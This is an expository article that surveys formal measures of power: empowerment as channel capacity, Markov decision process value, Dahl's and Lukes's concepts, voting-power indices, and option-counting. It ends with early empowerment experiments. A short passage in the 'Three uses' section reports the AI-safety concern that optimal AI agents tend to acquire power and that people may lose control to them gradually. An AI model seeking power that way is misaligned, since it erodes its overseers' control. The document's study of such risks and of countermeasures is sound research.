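# Empowerment and other formal measures of an agent's power, options and control

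## What a measure of power has to do, and the mathematics it uses

A formal measure of power is an attempt to express as a number how much an agent could bring about from its current situation, whatever it wants. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. The number depends on the agent's situation rather than its behavior. If a prisoner and a free man both sit still all afternoon, the free man still has more power, because he could have done much more.

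*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) begins with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle in sight and without comparing the lives they might lead with and without one. They would also rather be rich than poor, and free than in prison. Salge and colleagues think these preferences all reflect the value of preparedness, the idea that it is good to keep one's options open, other things equal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money helps with most goals, and a person in restraints can pursue very few.

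Neither description mentions a particular goal, which makes power hard to measure. A measure of power must either leave out the agent's goals or account for all the goals it might have.

### The two rooms

A small example is enough to show that the matter is not obvious. Room A has two levers. Each leads surely to its own end state, so whoever pulls the first lever always ends in A1, and whoever pulls the second always ends in A2. Room B has three levers, and they are less reliable. Each reaches its own end state with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1:

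| Room B | ends in B1 | ends in B2 | ends in B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first lever | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| second lever | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| third lever | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The person in either room knows the probabilities, pulls one lever once, and stays in the end state it leads to. Nobody has said which end states are pleasant.

In room A the occupant always gets the end state she pulls for, but she has only two to choose from. In room B she has three, but she misses her target one time in five. If she only wants to avoid one end state, she can rule it out in room A by pulling the other lever. In room B that state keeps at least a one-in-ten chance whatever she pulls. Different measures of power rank the rooms differently, and they draw on two bodies of mathematics.

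### States, actions and the value of a choice

The first is the theory of Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto divide the world into an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. One step later the agent receives a reward (a single number) and the environment enters a new state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The 0.8s and 0.1s of room B are transition probabilities. "Markov" means that a state has to include everything about the past that affects the future.

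Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, which usually includes a robot's own motors. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, regardless of what the agent knows. For example, a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

One of their examples shows why the number of actions listed for an agent can be a misleading measure of its power. A mobile robot collects empty cans in an office, and its battery has two charge levels. With a high charge, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. With a low charge, it can search, wait, or go home and recharge. The robot has more actions when its charge is low, but nobody would say that it gains power as its battery drains. The modellers left recharging out of the first list only because it would be foolish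 when the charge is high.

A few more terms describe how an agent acts and how well it does:

- A policy is a rule that fixes, for every state, how likely the agent is to take each action.
- The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, after a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, has shrunk each reward once for every step of delay.
- The value of a policy in a state is the return that the agent can expect if it follows the policy from there.
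- The optimal value, V(s), is the highest value that any policy achieves.

Optimal value obeys the Bellman equation, in which r(s, a) is the immediate reward:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. The most an agent can get from its current state is therefore the best combination of what it gets now and the most it can get from whichever state comes next. One can calculate this value by starting at the end and working backwards.

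A trader with a load of wool stands at a fork in the road. He can sell it on the spot for 5. He can walk left to a village, where the only buyer pays 6. Or he can walk right to a town with two buyers, one who pays 4 for certain and one who pays 10 half the time and otherwise nothing. The discount factor is 0.9 per step. The village is worth 6, and the town is worth 5, because the risky buyer pays 5 on average and the safe one pays 4. Discounted one step back to the fork, the village is worth 5.4 and the town 4.5, while selling at once is worth 5. The optimal value at the fork is therefore 5.4, and the optimal policy goes left. A policy of going to town and always choosing the safe buyer has a value of 3.6 at the fork.

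Small changes to the problem can change the trader's best choice. With a discount of 0.8, the village is worth 4.8 from the fork, and the trader should sell where he stands. He should also sell there if his horizon, the number of steps ahead that the calculation covers, is one step instead of two, because the calculation then leaves out the village and the town. If the risky buyer in town pays 16, the town is worth 8, the fork is worth 7.2, and the trader should go right.

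That last change matters most for measuring power. Only the rewards changed, and the value of the same fork rose from 5.4 to 7.2. Turner and colleagues read the optimal value under one reward function as the agent's ability to achieve one goal, but a measure of power has to cover more than one. In the first version of the story, the town's second buyer was worth nothing to the trader, who was going to the village anyway. To somebody who did not yet know the prices, a second buyer would be a second chance at a good price. So Turner and colleagues remove the rewards, keep the states, actions and transition probabilities, and average the optimal value over many possible reward functions.

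An agent that knows all the probabilities can compute its optimal value as the trader did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines reinforcement learning as finding an approximately optimal policy by interacting with the environment, without a fully specified model.

### Bits and channels

The second body of mathematics is information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948, and which has no place for rewards at all. Its basic quantity is entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it:

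H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because an observer who always guesses heads will seldom be surprised. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty that remains about Y, on average, once X is known. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

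I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

It is the average amount that one learns about Y by observing X, and it comes out the same in the other direction.

A badly wired wall switch controls a lamp, and one time in ten the lamp does the opposite of what the switch should make it do. Someone sets the switch up half the time and down half the time, so the lamp is on half the time and its entropy is 1 bit. For someone who knows the switch's position, the remaining uncertainty about the lamp is 0.469 bits, the entropy of an event with probability 0.9. The mutual information between switch and lamp is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

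This figure depends on how the person uses the switch. If she sets it to up nine times in ten, the lamp is on 82% of the time, its entropy falls to 0.680 bits, and the mutual information is only 0.211 bits. If she never touches it, the mutual information is zero. Channel capacity is the standard way to separate what the wiring permits from what she does with it. A channel is anything that turns an input into an output with given probabilities, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution over inputs can produce. For this switch, the best distribution is an even split between up and down, so the capacity is 0.531 bits however she uses it. A perfect switch has a capacity of 1 bit, and a perfect dial whose eight settings give eight different results has a capacity of 3 bits.

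An error rate of one in ten reduces the switch's capacity by nearly half. A switch that is wrong half the time has a capacity of zero, because the lamp would do the right thing just as often without it. A switch that is wrong nine times in ten has the same capacity as one that is wrong one time in ten. Someone who knows about the fault can push the switch the other way, but the capacity is the same even if she doesn't know. Mutual information depends on how well the outcomes distinguish the inputs, not on whether anyone gets the outcome she wants.

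The switch's capacity is easy to calculate because its two positions are alike. For channels without that symmetry, Salge and colleagues describe the usual method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It can start with all inputs equally likely. It scores each input by how much its outcomes differ from the average mix of outcomes, then shifts probability towards the inputs with high scores. It repeats both steps until the estimate of the capacity almost stops changing.

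Two cautions apply when reading capacity as influence. First, capacity is the highest rate at which a sender could transmit reliably over many uses of the channel. A thousand flicks of the bad switch could carry about 530 bits almost free of error if sender and receiver agreed on a good enough code, but a code doesn't help someone who wants to turn the light on once. Second, two variables can share information when neither controls the other. People who carry umbrellas are more often out in the rain, so umbrellas and rain share information, but carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, using the probabilities of what follows when one sets the input oneself instead of those observed without intervening.

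Other agents can also enter the calculation. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, model a person and a robot who act at the same time, so the next state depends on both actions. Holding the robot's policy fixed and averaging over its actions makes the robot part of the person's environment. Suppose that a household robot, rather than faulty wiring, reverses the lamp one time in ten. The person's channel still has a capacity of 0.531 bits. Even if nothing about the person or her switch changes, the capacity rises to 1 bit if the robot's designers stop it from interfering, and falls to zero if the robot sets the lamp by tossing a coin.

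### Three uses

Researchers first used such a measure as a motive for agents. Salge and colleagues want artificial agents that can decide what to do without a designer setting a task for each situation. They also want a stand-in for fitness that an organism could detect and pursue during its lifetime. Their candidate is empowerment, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses. They want the measure to be local, meaning that it can be computed from knowledge of the agent's own dynamics, and to apply to any kind of body without referring to a task. They acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to the state a designer wants if that state is not highly empowered.

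The other two uses are in AI safety. Optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that recognising an AI system that is amassing power requires a way to measure it. People can also lose control to such systems through many individually unremarkable transfers, and noticing that loss requires a measure of the power they still have.

The first of these worries leads designers to let an AI system pursue its task but penalize it for changing what could be reached or achieved, relative to a baseline such as doing nothing. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that two well-known penalties of this type measure what the system's actions rule out from the system's own perspective, rather than what humans are able to do.

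Heitzig and Potham's own proposal is an example of the third use, protecting or increasing people's power. The AI system in their model is not given and does not estimate any particular person's goals. It models how people would behave under each of many possible goals, and steers towards states from which they could attain many of them. A measure for this purpose has to meet more requirements than one for the other uses. People follow habits and social norms and make mistakes, so a measure that assumes they always act optimally will overstate what they can do. The measure must also combine the power of many people, which requires deciding how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Heitzig and Potham weight the total so heavily towards people with little power that adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves the total unchanged.

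## Power and freedom of choice in social science and philosophy before 2005

Political scientists and economists measured power and freedom numerically decades before anyone applied channel capacity to an agent's actions. Political scientists mostly studied power over other people, while economists asked how much freedom a set of options gives the person choosing from it.

### One person's power over another

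Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". By this definition, a policeman who sends traffic off its usual course has power over the drivers, but a man who stands on a street corner and commands them to keep to the right does not, because they would do so anyway.

Dahl measured A's power over B as the difference between two probabilities, M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A doesn't. Suppose a student named Jones has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a polite request doesn't change that. If Dahl threatens to fail him if he doesn't read it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. M is negative when A's action makes B less likely to do the thing, as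 when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn and the request makes the boy go swimming instead.

Dahl's measure of power, M, covers one response at a time, and he found no satisfactory way to combine several. For example, he could almost certainly get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding, for a particular study, that the two groups and the two responses were comparable.

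The same problem arises with the two rooms, if we set aside Dahl's restriction of power to relations among people. In room A, pulling the lever for an end state instead of the other lever raises that state's probability from 0 to 1, so M is 1. In room B it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, so M is 0.7. Room A gives stronger control over fewer outcomes, and Dahl's theory gives no way to weigh strength of control against number of outcomes. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, William Riker's 1964 comparison of formal definitions, includes a notion of power as the ability to restrict outcomes. If that means ruling some of them out, only the occupant of room A has power.

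Dahl, James March and a third colleague tried the idea on 34 United States senators who served from 1946 to 1954. To measure a senator's influence strictly, they needed to compare what the Senate did when he worked for a bill with what it did when he stayed out of it. Nobody had records of what senators did before a vote, so they used each senator's vote as a sign of it. Only three senators ranked in the top group on both foreign policy and taxes, and six who ranked high on taxes ranked low on foreign policy. Using votes this way has a serious flaw, which Dahl named the problem of the chameleon. A senator who takes no position in advance, guesses which side will win and votes with it will look extremely influential.

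### Issues that never come up, and wants that somebody else has shaped

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued against Dahl that A also exercises power over B by sustaining values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public debate. Dahl had studied New Haven, where a citizens' commission never vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and had concluded that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose. The voting record would be the same either way. Dahl's measure M could in principle distinguish the two cases, but only if someone knew what the mayor would have proposed without the commission.

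*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz 1963) also defines power narrowly. A has power over B only if their values conflict and B complies out of fear of a sanction. Suppose an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has exercised no power, since he would have got the same result unarmed. If the man is a saboteur who runs at the gate and is shot dead, he hasn't complied, so the sentry has used force rather than power. If the man ignores the order because he wants to die, and the sentry shoots him, Bachrach and Baratz say the victim had the power, because he used the sentry's fear of punishment for neglecting his duty to get what he wanted.

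On this account, nobody can possess power the way they possess money. A gun or a budget is only an instrument, and whether it works depends on what the other person values. The occupant of either room, alone with her levers, would have no power in the political sense. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), a reply to a critic, Bachrach and Baratz moved further from Dahl. They argued that in a reasonably stable polity, power is exercised mainly by those who shape or reinforce the prevailing norms, myths and procedures, rather than by decision-makers or agenda-setters.

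Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), added a third possibility, that A may get B to want what A wants B to want. Lukes suggests that this is "the supreme exercise of power" (quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power*, 2013). There is then no open conflict and no grievance to keep off an agenda. Lukes therefore defined A's exercise of power over B as affecting B in a way that goes against B's interests, rather than B's wishes. This makes power much harder to measure, because somebody has to say what B's interests are when B disagrees. Lukes's answer was roughly that what B would choose with some autonomy from A reveals B's interests, but observers will dispute what B would choose.

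The 2005 edition of Lukes's 1974 essay added a new introduction and two chapters and, according to *Lukes on power* (2010), left the original text unchanged. The newest edition, which the bookseller Hatchards dates to 19 March 2026, has a further introduction on the power debate today. Heitzig and Potham cite this edition when they object that empowerment has no clear connection with attaining goals.

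In the 2005 introduction Lukes conceded that he had defined the exercise of power rather than power itself, which a person may never need to use. He also granted that the powerful can advance other people's interests. Peter Morriss had already argued the first point in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), which treats power as an ability to bring outcomes about. A car that can do 120 miles an hour still has that ability when parked in the garage. Anyone who looks only at its journeys will underestimate its top speed, and anyone who looks only at the size of its engine may also be wrong, because the gearbox could be broken. Bachrach and Baratz had likewise warned against equating resources with power. But they see no power relation until B actually gives in, whereas Morriss counts abilities that are never used.

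Morriss distinguished a person's general abilities from what she is able to do in her current circumstances. A pianist without a piano still has the general ability to play, but she is not able to play at that moment. Morriss also took "power to" do something as the basic notion and resisted treating all power as "power over" somebody. A hermit with a good axe can do many things without having power over anyone. One person can also gain power over another by reducing what the other can do, as when someone locks the hermit's shed.

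### Power in a weighted vote

Power as an ability is easiest to measure in voting, because the rules fix exactly what each vote can do. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published an index of voting power in 1954, and John Banzhaf published another in 1965.

Suppose a company has three shareholders. Ann holds 50 shares, Bob 49 and Cat 1, and a motion needs 51 to pass. To compute the Shapley–Shubik index, we imagine them joining the yes side one at a time, in every possible order, and credit whoever brings the total to 51. Ann gets the credit in four of the six orders, whenever she isn't first, because the motion can't pass without her and her shares alone aren't enough. Bob gets it only in the order Ann, Bob, Cat, and Cat only in the order Ann, Cat, Bob.

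For the Banzhaf index, the order doesn't matter. We list the groups that can pass a motion, which are Ann and Bob, Ann and Cat, and all three. Then we count the groups that could no longer pass it if a given member left. Ann's count is three, and Bob and Cat have one each. Dividing each member's count by the total of five gives that member's index.

| | shares | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf | chance that this vote decides | chance of agreeing with the result |
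|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 66.7% | 60% | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| Bob | 49 | 16.7% | 20% | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| Cat | 1 | 16.7% | 20% | 1/4 | 5/8 |

Both indices give Bob's 49 shares the same power as Cat's single share. Banzhaf found a real case on the Nassau County Board of Supervisors in New York, where six representatives had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes and a motion needed 16. Any two of the three representatives with the most votes could pass a motion. The other three had five votes between them and could never change a result.

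The last two columns assume that each shareholder votes yes or no by the toss of a coin. The chance that a shareholder's vote is decisive then equals Dahl's M. A motion passes three times in four if Ann votes yes and never if she votes no, a difference of 3/4. For Bob the chances are 1/2 and 1/4, a difference of 1/4. Dahl had to estimate such differences from what senators did, so chameleons, who side with the expected winner, could look powerful. The index can be calculated from the voting rules alone, but it leaves out who wrote the motion and whether Bob and Cat are siblings who always vote alike.

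If Bob now sells Ann one share, she has 51 and decides everything, and the indices for Bob and Cat fall to zero. Bob will still agree with the result half the time. *Power and luck* takes up the political theorist Keith Dowding's claim that some people get what they want without trying, and that this is luck rather than power. When Bob agrees with the result, that is luck in this sense. Bachrach and Baratz had likewise rejected measuring a person's power by how many of their desires are satisfied.

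### Counting options

Economists reached a different kind of measure by asking which of two sets of options gives a person more freedom of choice. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, in a paper of 1990, required a ranking of such sets to meet three conditions:

- All sets with a single option give equal freedom, since there is nothing to choose.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
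- If we add the same new option to two sets, their ranking stays as it was.

Together, these harmless-looking conditions force us to rank sets by the number of options they contain. Tea alone ranks equal to coffee alone. Adding cocoa to both makes tea and cocoa equal to coffee and cocoa. By the same reasoning, coffee and cocoa equal coffee and milk, so tea and cocoa equal coffee and milk. Replacing one drink at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size tie. The second condition ranks some pair above some single drink, and adding the same new drinks to both shows that larger sets always rank above smaller ones.

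Pattanaik and Xu themselves noticed a problem with their third condition, which ignores how much a new option resembles those already available. By the first condition, a traveller who can only take a train is as free as one who can only take a red car. By the third, they remain equally free if each can also take a blue car. But most people would say that the traveller with a train and a car has more choice than the one with two cars. In later work, Pattanaik and Xu proposed counting groups of similar options, but someone then has to decide which options are similar.

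Counting also ranks the two rooms differently depending on what is counted. Counting levers puts room B ahead. But the theorem is about options a person can be sure of getting. The occupant can be sure of reaching two end states in room A and none in room B, so counting those puts room A ahead. If room B's wiring decayed until every lever led to every end state with equal probability, the levers would all do the same thing, but the number of levers would still be three.

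David Kreps, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), had already taken another route, by way of what the person may come to want. She chooses a menu now and an item from it later. Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse, and that if some extra items add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. Anyone whose ranking of menus fits these conditions ranks them as if by the formula

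V(menu) = Σ over s of [ max over x in the menu of U(x, s) ]

where each s is a possible future state of her tastes and U(x, s) is how much she would like item x in that state. For each future taste she takes the best item on the menu, and she adds up the results. A blue car next to a red one is worth nothing extra unless she might come to prefer blue. Turner and colleagues' average over reward functions has the same form.

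The formula also works for levers if expected satisfaction replaces certain satisfaction. If the occupant will like exactly one of her room's end states, and each is equally likely to be that one, room A scores 1 and room B scores 0.8. If instead she has an even chance of liking each end state, independently of the others, room A scores 0.75, because she likes at least one of its two end states with that probability. In room B, her best lever produces an end state she likes with probability 0, 0.8, 0.9 or 1 if she likes none, one, two or three of them, which averages 0.7625. Room B now scores slightly higher, although only the assumption about her preferences has changed.

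Kreps's formula values extra options only because a person may be unsure what she will want later. By this measure, a prisoner who is certain that he wants to stay in his cell loses nothing when the door is locked. Amartya Sen disagrees in his capability approach, which he set out from 1979 onwards. He called the things a person manages to do or be, such as eating well, moving about or taking part in the life of a community, her functionings. Her capability is the set of combinations of functionings open to her. A man who fasts and a man who starves have the same functioning with respect to food, but the man who fasts could have eaten. Sen thinks that this matters even if he was never going to eat.

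Sen also objected to measuring freedom by counting options. He argued that three dreadful options don't give as much freedom as three splendid ones, so a ranking of freedom must depend on what people value and have reason to value. Measuring goods isn't enough either, because a bicycle doesn't help a person who can't ride it get around. Sen's worry about wants was similar to Lukes's. People who have been poor or dominated for a long time may learn to want little, and could then score well on a measure of satisfied wants. Sen didn't supply a fixed list of capabilities or a set of weights, so two people can accept his approach and still rank the same lives differently.

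### Questions for any measure

- Is it about what the agent could do, or what the agent does? If it is about ability, which circumstances does it hold fixed? The pianist's score depends on whether the missing piano counts.
- Does it cover power over things, or over people, or both? People can resist or give way out of habit, and they can anticipate. A lever does none of this.
- Do all options count equally? Equal counting rewards a second car as much as a train and a dreadful option as much as a good one. Any other weighting needs a judgement of similarity or of value, and somebody has to make it.
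- Does it take wants as given? A measure built on current wants will miss the person who shaped them. One that ignores wants escapes this, at the price of Sen's objection.
- Whose power does it trade against whose? Shapley–Shubik shares always add up to one, so Ann can gain only if Bob or Cat loses. Counts of options can rise for everybody at once, but adding them across people treats one person's options as equal to another's, which is the sort of comparison that Dahl thought no general theory could settle.

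## Empowerment defined as channel capacity (2005–2008)

Counting an agent's actions misstates its control when several actions have the same result, or when one action has different results on different occasions. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure that handles both cases. They worked in artificial life, a field that studies living things by simulating simple ones. They wanted to know how an animal could tell good situations from bad ones before a bad one killed it, and were not studying power as such.

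Natural selection gives a species feedback mainly by killing some of its members, and a population is tiny compared with the number of behaviours its members might try. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore guessed that animals have a stand-in for fitness that takes the same form in every species. The familiar candidates, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, are each specific to one creature, but all of them bring more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to prefer positions that leave them more legal moves.

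The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster had stated the same idea as an ethical imperative in 1973: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." He gave no way to compute the number, and the maxim does not specify whose choices should increase. The Hertfordshire group's slogan, "everything else being equal, keep your options open", referred to the agent's own options.

### The definition

The agent takes n actions in a row, A₁ to Aₙ, and then reads its sensor, Sₙ. Each possible sequence of actions makes some readings more likely than others, so the sequences and the readings form a channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

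Eₙ = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ)

The number n is the horizon. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on whole action sequences, so it does not depend on how the agent usually acts. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying its empty body.

When the agent's actions fully determine the reading, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. The mutual information is H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ | A₁…Aₙ), and the second term is zero because the actions leave no uncertainty about the reading. The first term is largest when all reachable readings are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by choosing one action sequence for each reading and picking among those sequences with equal probability.

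In room A, the occupant can bring about two end states, so her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In room B, the three levers are alike, so the best distribution is again an even one. This makes the three end states equally likely, with an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Once we know which lever she pulled, the remaining uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which is 0.922 bits. Her empowerment in room B is therefore 1.585 − 0.922 = 0.663 bits, about two thirds of what she has in room A. With three levers, she would have 1 bit only if each lever worked about nine times in ten.

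If room B's wiring decayed until all the levers did the same thing, her empowerment would fall to zero, so the measure avoids that problem with counting levers. The red car and blue car problem and Sen's objection still apply, because in a deterministic world two outcomes that the agent can tell apart count as two, however similar or dreadful they are.

### Control that the agent cannot sense

The channel ends at the agent's own sensor, so empowerment excludes any influence the agent cannot perceive. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, a companion paper of 2005, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that her patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, he has no empowerment over that neuron. Likewise, turning a page with the left hand is the same action as turning it with the right if the agent sees only the page,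 but not if it also feels its hands.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv deliberately counted only the effects an agent can sense. They followed the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals perceive the world in terms of what they can do in it, and they didn't want the measure to depend on what an all-knowing observer would see. This makes sense for an animal looking for a good place to be, but it is odd as a measure of power. A factory owner whose chimney poisons a distant lake has no empowerment over the lake until he finds out about it.

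Capdepuy's doctoral thesis from the same university, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), split the loop into two channels, one from the agent's actions to the state of the world and another from that state to the agent's sensor. He proved that empowerment cannot exceed the capacity of either channel. It can fall below both when the agent mostly affects things it can't sense and mostly senses things it can't affect.

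Selection for empowerment would therefore tend to remove sensors that the animal's own actions do not affect. An animal that lives in total darkness would lose its eyes if maintaining them took any resources. But if it could produce a flash of light, it would keep both its eyes and the ability to flash, and Klyubin and his co-authors say this would happen whether or not the flash was useful to it.

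### Computing the capacity

Room B was easy because its levers are alike. Suppose that the occupant can't tell B2 from B3. Her first lever now gives the reading "B1" with probability 0.8, and the other two levers each give it with probability 0.1. An even choice among the levers is no longer best, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the distribution that is. Salge and colleagues set out its steps, here with logarithms to base 2:

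1. Start with a probability p(a) for each action, for example equal ones. None may be zero, because the algorithm can never raise a zero.
2. Compute the average mix of readings, q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s | a).
3. Score each action by how far its own readings depart from that mix: d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / q(s) ], summed over the readings.
4. Estimate the capacity as the average score, Σ p(a) d(a). Stop if the estimate has hardly moved since the last round.
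5. Otherwise multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, and go back to step 2.

For the occupant who confuses B2 with B3, the rounds go like this:

| | probability of first lever | score of first lever | score of each other lever | estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.333 | 0.663 | 0.216 | 0.365 |
| after one update | 0.405 | 0.523 | 0.298 | 0.389 |
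| after two updates | 0.443 | 0.458 | 0.346 | 0.396 |
| in the limit | 0.482 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

The first lever has the most distinctive result, so its probability rises. As she pulls it more often, its result becomes less distinctive and its score falls, until all the levers score the same. That common score is the capacity. Being unable to tell two end states apart lowers her capacity by 0.265 bits, although the levers do exactly what they did before. The second and third levers are now a single action for her, so only their combined probability matters.

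The algorithm has to score too many actions over long horizons, because it counts each sequence of moves as one action. An agent with five moves has 3,125 sequences of five steps and 9,765,625 sequences of ten. In a deterministic world, one can avoid listing them by finding the states the agent can reach in one step, then the states it can reach from those, and so on. In a noisy world, each sequence has its own distribution of outcomes and needs its own row in the table. Exact calculation is therefore practical only in small worlds over short horizons, and from 2011 onwards researchers worked on estimating empowerment in larger ones.

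### Boxes, mazes and sensors

The first experiments were on grids. An agent on an infinite square grid can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, and it senses its own position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Over five steps that is 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits wherever the agent starts.

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. If the box cannot move, empowerment is lower near it, falling to 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells. An agent right beside the box cannot reach the cell it occupies or the two farthest cells in line behind it, because going round takes too long. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, empowerment rises near it, to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinguishable combinations of the agent's position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but cannot see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere,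 as if there were no box. The formula was the same in every case and included nothing about the box's purpose.

The second world was a maze of ten cells by ten. With no chance involved, empowerment is again a count of reachable cells:

| horizon | least empowered cell | most empowered cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 bit (2 cells) | 2.32 bits (5 cells) |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits (3 cells) | 3.70 bits (13 cells) |
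| 5 steps | 3.46 bits (11 cells) | 5.52 bits (46 cells) |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits (about 23 cells) | 6.41 bits (85 cells) |

Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. This was encouraging because an agent can work out its empowerment from its own surroundings, while average distance depends on the whole maze. The relation was only rough, and it holds because the maze is similar throughout. Something beyond the ten-step horizon could matter greatly without affecting a cell's empowerment. Klyubin and his co-authors also described a case where the two measures should differ. If the maze contains a predator and an eaten agent can do nothing, empowerment is lower near the predator, but average distance is unchanged.

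In the companion paper, they let the agent's body change. A source at the centre of a grid gives off a signal that weakens with distance. The agent has up to 20 detectors at fixed places around it, and it senses only which of them receives the strongest signal. A simulated evolution started from five random layouts and added and removed detectors. It kept the layouts that scored highest on four-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty for each detector. They ran it at least ten times from each of six starting places, for 1,000 generations per run.

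At the source, and ten cells east of it, the best layouts reached 4.322 bits, or log₂ 20, the most that a sensor with 20 readings can carry. At the farthest place, 20 cells east and 20 cells along the other axis, the best was 2.807 bits. Near the source the detectors formed a blob, from which the agent could work out roughly where it was relative to the source. Farther away they formed an arc, which gave only the direction. *Keep Your Options Open* repeats the experiment one cell at a time and places the switch from blob to arc between 11 and 12 cells from the source. Arcs also appeared in the evolving populations closer to the source, but they scored lower than blobs there.

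Evolving the actions for a fixed sensor gave much vaguer results, with many different sets of moves tied for best. The researchers' explanation is that an agent may choose its actions freely but can only sense the signals available in its environment. They expected real muscles, which use energy, to leave an agent less freedom in choosing its actions.

### Having control and using it

Effective empowerment is the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows. Someone in room A who always pulls the first lever has an empowerment of 1 bit but an effective empowerment of zero. To raise her effective empowerment to 1 bit, she would have to pull the levers equally often, even if she preferred A1.

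An agent that seeks empowerment moves towards states from which it could do a lot. The simplest version, a greedy agent, works out the empowerment of the state that each available action leads to, and takes the action that leads to the highest value. A greedy agent standing in a corridor between the two rooms would go into room A. Once inside, it would have no reason to prefer either lever, because both lead to states from which it can do nothing.

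The 2008 paper applies the greedy rule to a standard problem in control engineering. A pole is hinged upright on a cart, and the controller can push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. The controller only maximised the ten-step empowerment of its next state, whereas designers normally reward it for keeping the pole upright. Its sensor was the pole's angle, sorted into 101 bins. Calculating the empowerment of a single state took 640,000 simulated runs, covering 1,024 sequences of pushes from each of 625 slightly different starting points.

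The controller balanced the pole. When the pole leans too far for the cart's pushes to stop it falling, empowerment drops abruptly to zero, so the controller steers away from those states. Empowerment was up to 0.07 bits higher when the pole leaned to one side while swinging back towards the vertical than when it was upright, but the cart's pushes can never bring the pole into that state.

This result is the strongest of the early ones, since the behaviour emerged over a long run from a rule that looked only 11 steps ahead. But it depends on the state with the most options also being the one engineers want. Klyubin and colleagues admit that the rule is useless if somebody wants the pole to fall to the right. They reply that it is easier to drop a balanced pole to the right than to raise a fallen one, so a highly empowered state is a good one to be in before a goal is known. The rule also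 requires a model of what every action would do, which many other proposals for self-motivated behaviour don't need.

### Knowing the situation, and watching as one goes

An agent's empowerment depends partly on what it knows. Suppose a staircase lamp has two switches and is on when they are in different positions. Somebody else sets the upper switch at random. A person at the lower switch who can't see the upper one has no empowerment over the lamp, because each position of her own switch leaves it on half the time. If she can see the upper switch, she has 1 bit of empowerment. Capdepuy's version of this example uses two binary inputs instead of a lamp. Klyubin and his co-authors call such knowledge a context, and a context can raise empowerment but never lower it.

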